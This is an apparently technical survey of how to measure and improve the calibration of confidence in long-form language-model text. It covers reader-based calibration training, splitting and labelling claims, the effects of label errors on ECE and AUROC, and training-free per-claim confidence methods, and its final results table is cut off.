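People often read a text to answer a question of their own, such as which illness a patient has. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) judge a text by how well it prepares readers to do this. A reader sees a text z, later faces a question x, and assigns probabilities f(x, z) to the possible answers. The model that wrote the text is calibrated for that reader if these probabilities are calibrated. They measured calibration in the ordinary sense, using the answer to which the reader gave the highest probability.

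This kind of calibration depends on the reader as well as the model. If 75% of the claims a model labels "likely" are true, the model is calibrated for someone who reads "likely" as 0.75 but not for someone who reads it as 0.95.

#### How the training worked

Band and colleagues had Llama 2 (7B), a model from 2023, write eight paragraphs for each of 10,000 prompts. Claude 2 combined each set of eight into one paragraph that stated how confident Llama seemed in each claim, based on how often the claim appeared. The researchers then trained Llama to write paragraphs of this kind itself.

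This first step makes the text reflect how consistently the model gives an answer, and a model can consistently give a wrong one. In the paper's illustration, the prompt is about the band that sang "No Distance Left to Run", and the combined paragraph gives 90% to Alt-J and 5% to Blur, the correct answer.

The second step used reinforcement learning to correct such errors. A simulated reader, built from two language models, listed the answers mentioned in a paragraph and assigned each a probability. Apart from some technical penalties, the reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. If the reader assigns 0.05 to Blur, the correct answer, the reward is −3.0. The reward rises to −0.7 if the reader assigns 0.5. Like the Brier score, the logarithm is a proper scoring rule.

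#### What the experiment found

The researchers turned TriviaQA questions into requests for a paragraph, then asked readers to answer the original questions from the paragraph alone. The ECE of human readers' forecasts fell from 0.163 after the first training step to 0.116 after the second. With a simulated reader, it fell from 0.166 to 0.108. A comparison model trained only for factual accuracy was no more accurate, but its text expressed almost no doubt, so its ECE was roughly equal to its error rate.

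To find human readers, Band and colleagues tested 117 crowdworkers and kept the 15 who did best at interpreting confidence statements. They later removed five whose answers no longer agreed well with Claude 2's, which probably made the human and simulated readers look more alike. Many of the confidence statements were also plain percentages. The results therefore don't show how an ordinary reader would interpret a paragraph full of "probably" and "I believe".

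The same models also wrote biographies of 500 people, a task they hadn't trained on, and Band and colleagues measured the confidence expressed in each claim. The ECE fell from 0.301 after the first step to 0.266 after the second. It had also fallen on TriviaQA, but the error on biographies was more than twice as large. Because the unit being scored changed along with the task, the comparison can't isolate the effect of writing biographies.

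#### Later studies of readers

In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), twelve people read biographies and explanations written by Qwen3-8B and highlighted whatever seemed uncertain. They often doubted specific names, dates and numbers, and usually wanted to look these up. They also doubted whole passages and the relations between statements. One participant asked how something observed in 1054 could have been first detected in 1968. Separate confidence scores for the two dates might not reveal this conflict.

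When a long passage was in doubt, participants rarely wanted to check every claim. They preferred to have the model rewrite or summarise the passage, to consult another model, or to abandon it. A unit of text can therefore suit fact-checking but be too small for what a reader wants to do.

Mei and colleagues then built an interface that marks doubts of several sizes and ranks them, and compared it with one that labels each sentence as having low, medium or high support. The 18 participants checked text more efficiently with the new interface and found the work less demanding. The new interface also explained each doubt and suggested what to do about it, so the choice of units may account for only part of the benefit.

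A larger experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), compared the units more directly. Marking uncertain tokens made people agree with the AI more often, without helping them detect errors. Marking uncertain relations made them click fewer links and search the web less. Only the marks on relations and on the whole output lowered people's confidence in their final answers. Showing exactly where a model is uncertain can therefore make readers more willing to accept its output, rather than more careful.

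Users' preferences are a poor guide to what a confidence score should refer to. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), participants preferred a display that coloured every phrase by its factuality score. But the researchers wrote the text and the scores by hand, so the study couldn't test whether real scores would help. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier research in which confidence scores improved the calibration of users' trust but not the accuracy of their decisions, because users couldn't tell right outputs from wrong ones when their scores were similar.

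### Importance and omission

Claim-level calibration normally gives a passing detail the same weight as the fact the reader wanted. To show how much this can hide, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 6,733 queries in paragraphs for *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. The model then made two altered copies of each reply, deleting the most important information in one and falsifying it in the other. In a paragraph about Geronimo's tribe, for example, it changed "Apache" to "Sioux". GPT-4o also decided which claims and facts were vital. The table shows the results for queries with a single answer.

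| Measure | Original | Key fact deleted | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Supported vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Replies with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Vital facts that the reply contains | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

Falsifying the key fact lowered the share of all claims that were supported by 6 points, but lowered the share of vital claims that were supported by 24 points. Flagging any reply with an unsupported vital claim was even more sensitive, but it also flagged 45% of the original replies. Importance is harder to judge in a biography, where no single fact answers the request. For open-ended queries, GPT-4o labelled about 11 of the 29 claims in an average reply as vital.

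A tester could give important claims more weight in the Brier score. If twenty claims all have a confidence of 0.95 and only the key claim is false, the ordinary Brier score is 0.048. Giving the key claim ten times the weight of each other claim raises the score to 0.31. An importance-weighted ECE is harder to interpret, because among claims with a confidence of 0.8, the true ones would have to make up 80% of the weight instead of 80% of the claims. It is clearer to leave the confidence as a probability and use importance to decide what to check.

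Weighting can't reveal an omission, since a missing fact has no confidence score. When Wanner and colleagues deleted the key fact in their experiment, the claim-based measures barely changed. Only the share of vital facts in the reply clearly fell.

Measuring omissions requires a list of facts that the answer should contain. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build this list from retrieved sources and have a language model rate each fact's relevance to the query and its importance to the topic. The combined rating wₖ of fact k gives a weighted recall:

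weighted recall = Σₖ wₖcₖ / Σₖ wₖ

Here cₖ is 1 if the answer contains the fact and 0 if it doesn't. If a biography includes two facts with weight 0.5 each but omits one with weight 1, its ordinary recall is 67% and its weighted recall is 50%. Jafari and colleagues conclude that current models are much better at making supported claims than at covering the relevant facts, but three of their six models had higher recall than precision on LongFact, a set of requests for long factual answers.

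Readers' forecasts can reflect omissions if someone asks about the missing fact. When a paragraph gave no answer to a question, Band and colleagues counted the omission as a wrong answer with a confidence of 1. This rule is deliberately harsh, because a reader who finds no answer might remain unsure.

### Hedged, vague and uncheckable claims

"Sugeno may have received the award in 2010" is hard to grade because it could be acceptable even if the correct year were 2011. For such cases in biographies, Band and colleagues separated the factual claim from the hedge and converted the hedge into a probability. They gave Claude 2 a list, based on a 1990 human study, that assigns 0.3 to "possible", 0.75 to "likely" and 0.95 to "almost certain". In this example, the claim becomes that Sugeno received the award in 2010, and the wording of the hedge determines its confidence.

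A separate confidence score for a hedged sentence can confuse readers. If a screen shows 0.95 beside "He probably received the award in 2010", a reader can't tell whether 0.95 is the probability that the year is right or that "probably" is appropriate. Even when a sentence includes an explicit number, it can be unclear exactly what claim the number covers. One of Band and colleagues' generated biographies expresses 75% confidence that a designer worked for "teams like Ferrari and McLaren", which could mean both teams, either one, or Formula 1 teams in general.

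Models can also avoid errors by being vague. "He received an award around 2010" is safer than naming the award and the year. Band and colleagues suggest vagueness as a reason why their model, after its first training step, unexpectedly made more accurate claims than the model trained for factual accuracy. A comparison of two models should therefore check how specific their claims are, or it may favour the less informative one.

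Some statements, such as advice and praise, are neither true nor false. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer) criticises earlier metrics for assuming that every claim is verifiable. A probability of truth has no meaning for a statement like "His work is inspiring", so a tester should leave such statements out of the calibration error and report how much of the text went unscored.

The available sources also may not settle whether a claim is true. Jafari and colleagues distinguish contradicted claims from unsupported ones, which the sources neither support nor contradict, and unsupported claims were the largest group for every model and dataset. In biographies, the sources supported only 13% of GPT-4o mini's claims. Counting the rest as false would make a confidence of 0.9 look 77 points too high. Using Wikipedia and Google, Zhao and colleagues found support for over 90% of GPT-4o's biographical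 claims, so much of this apparent overconfidence could come from missing evidence.

### Matching the unit to the decision

A confidence score should refer to whatever would make the decision a mistake if it turned out to be false.

| Decision | What the score should refer to |
|---|---|
| Whether to look up the year of an award | The claim that gives the year |
| Whether to flag a name while the model is writing | The entity, judged within its sentence |
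| Whether to publish a text unedited | The truth of all the claims that matter |
| Whether to pass a question to a stronger model | The whole answer reaching the required quality |
| Which action to take after reading | The reader's forecast about the relevant fact |

For individual claims, a reader can combine confidence with importance. If checking a claim costs c, an uncorrected error costs L and a check always finds the error, the claim is worth checking when

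(1 − p) · L > c

Suppose a check takes one minute. A minor detail with a confidence of 0.8 isn't worth checking if an error would waste three minutes, because the expected loss is 0.6 minutes. A key fact with a confidence of 0.95 is worth checking if an error would waste an hour, because the expected loss is three minutes. Comparing the expected loss with the time a check takes requires calibrated probabilities. If a reader has time for exactly five checks and every error would waste the same amount of time, the reader needs only a score that ranks the claims within the text.

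To find out whether a quiz result carries over to biographies, a tester should compare quiz answers with individual claims in the biographies. The quiz can't show how errors cluster within a biography, so a publisher who wants to know how often a whole biography is free of errors also needs a sample of complete, graded biographies.

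## Splitting text into claims and labelling them

A quiz comes with separate questions and reference answers, but a biography has neither, so someone has to extract its claims and decide which are true before a tester can compare them with quiz answers. Mistakes in either step can look like poor calibration in the model that wrote the biography.

### One biography, step by step

Suppose a model writes this about an invented chemist:

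"Ilse Korvin was a Hungarian chemist whose work still inspires students. She studied in Vienna and received her doctorate in Graz in 1931. In 1948 she won the Lindqvist Medal for her research on dyes and emigrated to Canada."

The usual procedure has six steps, and language models now do most of the work.

1. Split the text. The last sentence, for example, contains claims about a medal and about a move to Canada.
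2. Rewrite each claim so that it stands alone. "She won it for her research on dyes" becomes "Ilse Korvin won the Lindqvist Medal for her research on dyes".
3. Drop what nobody can check, such as the remark that her work still inspires students.
4. Remove duplicates. If the list contains both "Korvin had a doctorate" and "Korvin received her doctorate in 1931", only the more specific claim stays.
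5. Look for evidence on each claim in an encyclopedia or with a search engine.
6. Label each claim supported, contradicted or undecided.

In this example, the sources give 1933 as the year of the doctorate. They confirm that Korvin emigrated to Canada but don't give the year. The table shows two reasonable ways to split the text and the resulting labels.

| Larger claim | Label | Smaller claims | Labels |
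|---|---|---|---|
| Korvin was a Hungarian chemist | Supported | She was Hungarian; she was a chemist | Both supported |
| Korvin studied in Vienna | Supported | The same claim | Supported |
| Korvin received her doctorate in Graz in 1931 | Contradicted | Doctorate in Graz; doctorate in 1931 | Supported; contradicted |
| Korvin won the Lindqvist Medal in 1948 for her research on dyes | Supported | Won the medal; in 1948; for research on dyes | All supported |
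| Korvin emigrated to Canada in 1948 | Undecided | Emigrated to Canada; emigrated in 1948 | Supported; undecided |

Now suppose that every claim has a confidence of 0.9 and that thousands of biographies have the same proportions of labels.

| Split | Undecided claims | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten smaller claims | Left out | 89% | 0.01 |
| Ten smaller claims | Counted as false | 80% | 0.10 |
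| Five larger claims | Left out | 75% | 0.15 |
| Five larger claims | Counted as false | 60% | 0.30 |

The text, the evidence and the confidence values are the same in every row, but the ECE ranges from 0.01 to 0.30. Larger claims are more often wrong because a single false detail makes the whole claim false. A good confidence score would therefore be lower for larger claims.

The smaller claims are usually easier to compare with quiz questions, because a question like "In what year did Korvin receive her doctorate?" presupposes the doctorate and tests only the year.

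### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Much of this procedure comes from *FActScore*, by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023). They split a text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and calculated the share that a chosen source supports. Their method assumes that support is never debatable, that all facts matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They tested it on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because this combination roughly meets those assumptions.

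Human annotators corrected an automatic split of biographies of 183 people into individual facts, and other annotators labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. A biography contained 26 to 41 facts on average and cost about $4 to label. The systems, all from 2023, scored from 42.5% for InstructGPT to 71.5% for the search-based PerplexityAI. These scores depend heavily on how irrelevant facts are counted. The published percentages imply that irrelevant facts stayed in the total and so counted against the model. Leaving them out would raise PerplexityAI's score to about 85%.

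Min and colleagues also automated the labelling, using a program that retrieves Wikipedia passages and a language model that judges whether they support each fact. The best automatic scores came within two percentage points of the human ones, but these scores are averages over many facts and don't show how accurate the individual labels are. On ChatGPT's biographies, the checker with the most accurate average was off by 0.4 points. It was worse at identifying individual unsupported facts, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 70.5, than a checker whose average was off by 6.8 points but whose F1 score was 80.2. Missed errors and false alarms can cancel out in an average, but they may not in a calibration test, which compares labels with confidence at each level.

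SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), from 2024, checks claims with a search engine instead of a fixed source, as *HalluLens* (2025) explains. It keeps FActScore's splitting prompt almost unchanged, then rewrites vague references and discards claims it judges irrelevant. The choice of source affects the count of unsupported claims more than the count of supported ones. When *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google Search with Wikipedia, its counts had a correlation with SAFE's of 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims.

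Song and colleagues found faults in both FActScore and SAFE when they developed VeriScore. FActScore left pronouns unresolved, as in "His notable film credits include The Game". SAFE extracted trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number", and its relevance check removed some claims that could have been verified. SAFE also split one statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, ranging from "Longwood House is a place" to the claim that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. Overlapping claims give one statement extra weight in both the accuracy and the ECE.

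VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. The extracting model is given neighbouring sentences, so it can replace pronouns as it splits the text. Three raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 judgments. But they were told to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, which VeriScore removes by design, so the result doesn't show that its claims are the right size. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure of factuality.

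### Claims that are too small or too large

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates the problem of claim size with the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." The RefChecker system extracts "France has population of 64.5 million" as a separate claim. A checker who finds a figure that includes the overseas departments may then call a true statement false. VeriScore keeps the sentence whole, so the entire claim counts as false even if only the year is wrong.

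TriQua instead stores a core claim with its qualifiers attached and labels each part separately. If a claim has three parts and only the year is wrong, the other two are still labelled correct. TriQua also counts a repeated part only once, so a sentence about the two trophies Ronaldo won as a Corinthians player contains three pieces of information (the club and each trophy), even if the extractor attaches the club to both trophies.

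Liu and colleagues compared the three systems with human scores for 157 of the FActScore biographies, using five models for extraction and checking. TriQua's score for a biography was off by 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points on average, VeriScore's by 8.7 to 9.0 and RefChecker's by 8.5 to 10.1. TriQua's advantage is consistent but small. The human scores use FActScore's own division of the text into claims, so part of the remaining error may reflect a different choice of claims. A calibration test with partial credit would also need a separate confidence for each qualifier, since a single probability of 0.9 can't be compared with a claim that is two-thirds correct.

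Some claims can't be divided without losing part of their meaning. Song and colleagues give the example of the claim that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. Evidence that he won and that he had this reputation doesn't establish that the victory strengthened it.

Splitting a claim into parts also doesn't always make checking more accurate. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tested splitting on real-world claims with hand-labelled parts. It helped when each part had its own matching evidence and reliable labels, but it could make no difference or reduce accuracy when the evidence was coarse or the labels were noisy.

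### True claims that add up to a false story

A biography can be false even if every claim in it has support. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, describe a model-written biography of Dick Hanley in which he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The dates come from two men with that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. Wikipedia supports each claim for one of the two men, so the biography has a FActScore of 100%, but a reader will believe that both dates belong to the same man.

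Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia and gave models retrieved passages, which often covered more than one person with the same name. Four open-weight models, including two versions of Llama 2, tended to mix these people up. D-FActScore, the repaired version of FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the person who best fits the group and checks every claim in it against that person's page. Llama and another model, Tulu, scored 8% to 16% lower on D-FActScore than on FActScore. The names were chosen for their ambiguity and the models are from 2023, so the figures don't show how common such mix-ups are in ordinary biographies.

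The example also shows a limit of comparing claims with short questions. A correct answer to "When did Dick Hanley die?" is 1970, and a model could reasonably give it high confidence, but the same date is an error in a biography of the swimmer. Rewriting the claim as "Dick Hanley, the swimmer born in 1936, died in 1970" keeps its original meaning, and a matching short question would need the same description.

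### How to judge a split

Researchers increasingly evaluate the splitting step separately from the checking step. According to Liu and colleagues' review, common tests are whether the text implies each claim, whether each claim makes sense without its context and whether the list covers everything in the text. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses five criteria: verifiability, coherence, clarity, completeness and uniqueness. Experts applied them to claims from 429 sentences without knowing which method had produced the claims.

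Each kind of fault affects measured calibration differently. An omitted claim has no effect on the ECE, even if it is false and the model was sure of it. A duplicated claim counts twice. A claim that has lost its context may get the wrong label. The splitter can also change a claim. *DecMetrics* (2025) gives the example of a birth date. If the splitter replaces a wrong date with the correct one, the claim passes the check even though the original text was wrong.

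In a hand check of veterinary answers, *VetScore* (2026) reports splitting problems in 11 of 120 segments (9%). Five had slightly changed in meaning, three were incompletely split, two had an unresolved reference and one produced an uninformative claim. Most of the problems were minor, and none of the claims was invented. If these results are typical, labelling probably causes more errors than splitting.

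### What label errors do to calibration

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested an automatic labeller, Claude Sonnet 4 with web search. It picks out names, dates, numbers and citations and labels each one as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. Only items labelled as supported count as correct. The researchers had a language model rephrase Wikipedia passages and insert known errors. In 100 passages, the labeller caught 729 of 904 inserted errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

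If 10% of the entities in a text are wrong, the labeller flags 80.6% of these and 15.8% of the other 90%:

0.10 × 0.806 + 0.90 × 0.158 ≈ 0.22

The text thus appears to have an error rate of 22%, more than twice the true rate. Nearly two thirds of the entities flagged as errors are correct. False alarms matter more than missed errors here because most of the text is correct.

The same calculation works at each level of confidence. Let s be the share of errors the labeller catches and f the share of correct items it wrongly flags. If a model is perfectly calibrated, items with confidence p will have

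measured accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − s)

The table applies Obeso and colleagues' rates and counts everything the labeller doesn't flag as correct.

| Confidence and true accuracy | Measured accuracy | Apparent overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 39% | −9 |
| 0.50 | 52% | −2 |
| 0.70 | 65% | 5 |
| 0.90 | 78% | 12 |
| 1.00 | 84% | 16 |

A perfectly calibrated model that gives every claim a confidence of 0.9 would get an ECE of 0.12. If the same model had an ECE near zero on a quiz with reliable reference answers, a tester could wrongly conclude that its calibration doesn't carry over to biographies.

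The apparent underconfidence at the top of the table depends on how the tester treats unlabelled text. In Obeso and colleagues' test, the labeller was right about every planted error it selected for checking, but it never selected the other 175. If the tester excludes unselected text instead of counting it as correct, and the labeller selects every sound entity, the underconfidence disappears, while the apparent error rate in the earlier example rises only from 22.3% to 22.7%.

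A tester who knows both rates can solve for the true error rate e from the measured rate m:

e = (m − f) / (s − f)

With m = 0.223, this gives back 10%. But the result is sensitive to the false-alarm rate f, and if the tester believes f is 10% instead of 15.8%, the formula gives 17%. The rates may also differ between planted and natural errors. Obeso and colleagues expect rephrased Wikipedia text to be easier to verify than a model's own mistakes. They built the labels to train an error detector and told the labeller to be sceptical of obscure claims, which suits a detector better than a calibration test.

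### Label errors and ranking

Random label errors also pull the AUROC towards 0.5. In an appendix on label noise, Amit and colleagues show that if half the items are correct and a share r of all labels is wrong at random, a true AUROC of A falls on average by

r · |2A − 1|

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect confidence score has a measured AUROC of 0.90, and a score with a true AUROC of 0.70 has a measured AUROC of 0.66. If the wrong labels fall on the items with the most extreme scores, the AUROC can shift by up to twice the label error rate, or 0.20 here.

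The loss can be much greater in a biography, where errors are a minority. At Obeso and colleagues' rates, with 10% true errors, about 97.5% of the items labelled correct really are correct, but only 36% of those labelled false are really false. If labelling mistakes are unrelated to confidence, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(0.975 + 0.36 − 1)

A perfect confidence score would then have a measured AUROC of only 0.67, and one with a true AUROC of 0.80 would measure 0.60. Methods would keep their ranking on average, but the differences between them would shrink to about a third of their true size.

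#### Errors that the labels and the score share

The ranking of confidence methods can change if labelling mistakes are related to the confidence score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that this shared bias systematically distorts the AUROC, so a larger sample won't remove the distortion. They demonstrated this on short answers, using eight confidence methods, four models, four datasets and seven grading methods.

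The main example is answer length. The probability of a whole answer falls as the answer gets longer, and some grading methods that count words shared with a reference answer also penalise length. A long but correct answer may therefore get both a low confidence and the label "incorrect", which makes the confidence method look good at finding errors. Under several such grading methods, answer length used as a confidence score was competitive with real confidence methods, but it ranked last when language models did the grading.

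Santilli and colleagues also had four people grade each of 450 answers. Language-model judges agreed best with the human graders. The researchers recommend such judges where possible but warn against using the same model both as the judge and as part of the confidence method.

When a model labels its own claims from memory, its confidence scores can look more accurate than they are. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are true, and the model gives a confidence of 0.95 to all the true claims and ten of the false ones, and 0.2 to the other ten. Its true AUROC is 0.75. If the same model labels the claims from memory, it will mark the ten false claims it rated 0.95 as correct. The measured AUROC will then be 1.00, and accuracy at a confidence of 0.95 will appear to be 100% instead of 89%. Retrieved evidence reduces this problem, but the model may still interpret an ambiguous passage in line with its original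 confidence.

Obscurity could cause a similar bias in biographies. Little-known people have fewer sources, so more true claims about them will lack support. If a model also gives lower confidence to claims about such people, counting unsupported claims as false will make its ranking look better than it is. Santilli and colleagues didn't test for this bias, but Min and colleagues found some claims that could be mislabelled this way. They checked 30 facts about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support and found support for three elsewhere on the web.

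### Checks on the labels

Readers of a calibration result for long text should first look for a sample of labels that people checked without seeing the model's confidence or the automatic label. Checking matters because automatic labels can be wrong. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) overturned 15 of 20 automatic "contradicted" labels by hand.

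The size of the sample also matters. If people check 200 randomly chosen claims, of which 10% are false, and the labeller has the error rates found by Obeso and colleagues, they can estimate its false-alarm rate to within about 5 percentage points. They can estimate the share of errors it catches only to within about 17 points, because the sample contains just 20 false claims. Checking more of the claims the labeller flagged gives a more precise estimate of how many of its flags are right. To find missed errors, people also need to check claims it accepted and read the original text for claims it never extracted. The sample should cover every level of confidence, since the labeller may make more mistakes on the obscure claims where confidence is low.

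Disagreement between human annotators limits how precisely anyone can measure the labeller's errors. In Min and colleagues' study, two annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the model that wrote the biographies. All three annotators agreed on 82% of 50 claims from VeriScore. Obeso and colleagues' human annotations matched the automatic labels for 84% of 50 entities, but with so few entities the true rate could be from about 71% to 92%.

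Raw agreement can also overstate how reliable the labels are. If two people each choose 90% of claims at random and label them as supported, they will agree on about 82% of claims by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two people who each label 90% of claims as supported agree on 90% of claims, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

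Finally, a paper should state how many claims were undecided and how it counted them. When people checked 320 of VeriScore's claims against search results, they found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. VeriScore combines the last two groups, which makes the accuracy 55%. Leaving out the inconclusive claims makes it 95%. A confidence of 0.9 on every claim would look 35 points too high under the first rule and 5 points too low under the second. Leaving claims out could also distort the accuracy, because those without clear evidence may be false more often than the rest. It is safest to publish the calibration error under both rules, along with the number of claims in each group.

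## Methods for scoring each claim without extra training

After splitting a biography into claims and labelling them, a tester still needs a confidence score for each one. Four methods used in closed-format tests can provide it without training a separate detector: token probabilities, sampling agreement, self-judged probability and stated confidence. Each needs some adaptation for prose.

Two comparisons provide most of the evidence. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open-weight models, all from 2024 or earlier. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested five somewhat newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

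Suppose a model writes "She received her doctorate in 1931" in a biography of Ilse Korvin, a fictional chemist. The correct year is 1933, so a good method should give the claim a low score.

### Probabilities of the claim's own tokens

The simplest score is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the claim's words. Suppose these are 0.40 for "received", 0.95 for "her", 0.60 for "doctorate", 0.90 for "in" and 0.44 for "1931". The product is 0.09, but much of this uncertainty is about wording, because the model could also have written "earned" or "PhD". The geometric mean, which corrects for length, is 0.62 and also reflects uncertainty about wording.

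Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that a model can be uncertain about which claim to make next, which words to use or which fact to give, and that only uncertainty about the fact suggests an error. Their score, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), is designed to isolate that uncertainty. It uses a small language-inference model, which judges whether one text implies or contradicts another, to compare the original text with versions that substitute other words the generating model was likely to use.

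| Next word after "She received her doctorate in" | Probability | Relation to the original claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 0.44 | Same meaning |
| 1933 | 0.22 | Contradiction |
| 1932 | 0.14 | Contradiction |
| chemistry | 0.15 | Different kind of claim |
| Graz | 0.05 | Different kind of claim |

The score for a word is

CCP = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradiction)]

For "1931", this is 0.44 / 0.80 = 0.55. "Received" and "doctorate" each score 1 if their likely alternatives are synonyms or begin a different claim. Function words such as "in" always score 1, so in that case the product for the whole claim is also 0.55.

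Fadeeva and colleagues found that claim-conditioned probability (CCP) clearly outperformed simpler scores on biographies written by seven models in four languages. In a biography of Madonna, for example, CCP flagged a wrong number of Grammy awards, while the product of token probabilities flagged a correct claim.

A later comparison by Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, was less favourable to CCP. It measured how well different scores detected false claims in biographies. Across five open-weight models, sampling agreement averaged 0.85 and CCP averaged 0.65. CCP was barely above the 0.64 for the highest token entropy in the claim, a simple measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. CCP excludes uncertainty about wording, but it can't detect a false year to which the model assigns high probability. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language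 Models* (2024) notes that token scores in general have this limitation, since every token in a false claim can be likely given the preceding text.

### Agreement with other answers

To measure sampling agreement, a tester asks for the biography again, perhaps ten times, and has a language model check whether each new version supports the original claim. Suppose four versions give 1931, three give another year and three don't mention when Korvin received her doctorate. The score depends on how the tester treats the three versions that omit the year.

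| Treatment of silence | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Counts against the claim | 4 / 10 | 0.40 |
| Ignored | 4 / 7 | 0.57 |
| Counts the same as support | 7 / 10 | 0.70 |

*Graph-based scores* also use the other claims in the sampled versions. The tester collects every distinct claim from all the versions and links each one to the versions that support it. A claim scores highly if it is close to the centre of this network. One such score, closeness centrality, is the smallest possible total distance from a claim to everything else in the network, divided by the claim's actual total distance.

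Suppose the ten versions contain 60 other distinct claims, 45 of which share a version with the 1931 claim. The 1931 claim is one step from the four versions that support it, three steps from the other six, two steps from those 45 claims, and four steps from the remaining 15. The total distance is 4 + 18 + 90 + 60 = 172. The smallest possible total is 10 + 120 = 130, so the score is 130/172, or 0.76. This is much higher than the agreement of 0.40 calculated from the same ten biographies.

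*SeSE* (2025) builds the same kind of network but scores claims by how often a random walk through it would reach them. *GRACE* (2026) notes that the graph-based approach is limited because a false claim also becomes central if the model keeps repeating it.

#### Turning the claim into a question

A tester can also ask "In what year did Ilse Korvin receive her doctorate?" several times and compare the short answers. This might help when a model makes an early mistake and then writes a story consistent with it. Fan and colleagues describe a biography in which the model gave the wrong profession and invented a matching career. Other samples from the model contained similar stories, but the model gave inconsistent answers when asked about the profession alone.

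The comparison has to include the original claim. In the version Bouchard and colleagues tested, the score measures only whether the short answers agree with each other. If the first answer is 1933 and four of the next five are also 1933, exact matching gives a score of 0.80, even though these answers contradict the claim that the year was 1931. Fan and colleagues instead check the answers against the claim and the claims before it.

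Some claims are also hard to turn into useful questions. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". Asking for her profession allows several correct answers, such as comedian or writer, while asking whether she was an actor gives the answer away.

### Asking the model about the claim

Self-judged probability, or P(True), works for a claim as it does for a short answer. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.66 and "False" 0.22, the score for the 1931 claim is 0.66/(0.66 + 0.22) = 0.75. The prompt can contain the claim alone or add context, such as the original request or the passage the claim came from. Context can help the model identify the right person when several share a name.

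Zhang and colleagues measured stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, so a reply of 8 means 0.80. Bouchard and colleagues offered six phrases, from "No chance" (0%) to "Almost certain" (100%).

The next table compares the number of model calls each method needs for a biography with 25 claims. Every method also needs one call to split the biography into claims. The counts for sampling are based on ten extra biographies, and the counts for questions are based on one question per claim and six answers per question.

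| Method | Score for the 1931 claim | Further model calls | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 0.09 | None | Token probabilities |
| CCP | 0.55 | None, but a small model compares the likely words | Probabilities of alternative tokens |
| Sampling agreement, silence counts against the claim | 0.40 | 10 full answers | Text only |
| Closeness centrality | 0.76 | About 30, including 10 full answers | Text only |
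| Consistency of answers to a question | 0.80 | 175 | Text only |
| P(True) | 0.75 | 25 one-word replies | Probabilities of "True" and "False" |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 25 short replies | Text only |

The number of calls is only a rough measure of compute, because a full biography takes far longer to generate than the word "True". Sampling agreement also needs 250 comparisons between claims and biographies, and the graph-based score needs about 750. A small language-inference model can make these comparisons with little compute. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, asking the model about its claims took 30 minutes for 500 samples, while sampling 20 further answers and comparing them took 1.3 hours.

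### Five methods on three kinds of text

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, which first appeared in 2024, covers two sizes of Llama 3, two of Mistral and three of Qwen2. The models wrote 500 biographies, answered 1,140 LongFact questions on 38 topics, and described 7,917 people and things from real chatbot conversations (the WildHallu set). GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search. Zhang and colleagues checked 30 samples by hand and found a combined error rate of 6.4% for the splitting and labelling.

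The table gives the average ECE and AUROC of the three smallest models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Biographies, ECE / AUROC | LongFact, ECE / AUROC | WildHallu, ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement, silence counts against the claim | 0.12 / 0.83 | 0.08 / 0.80 | 0.11 / 0.82 |
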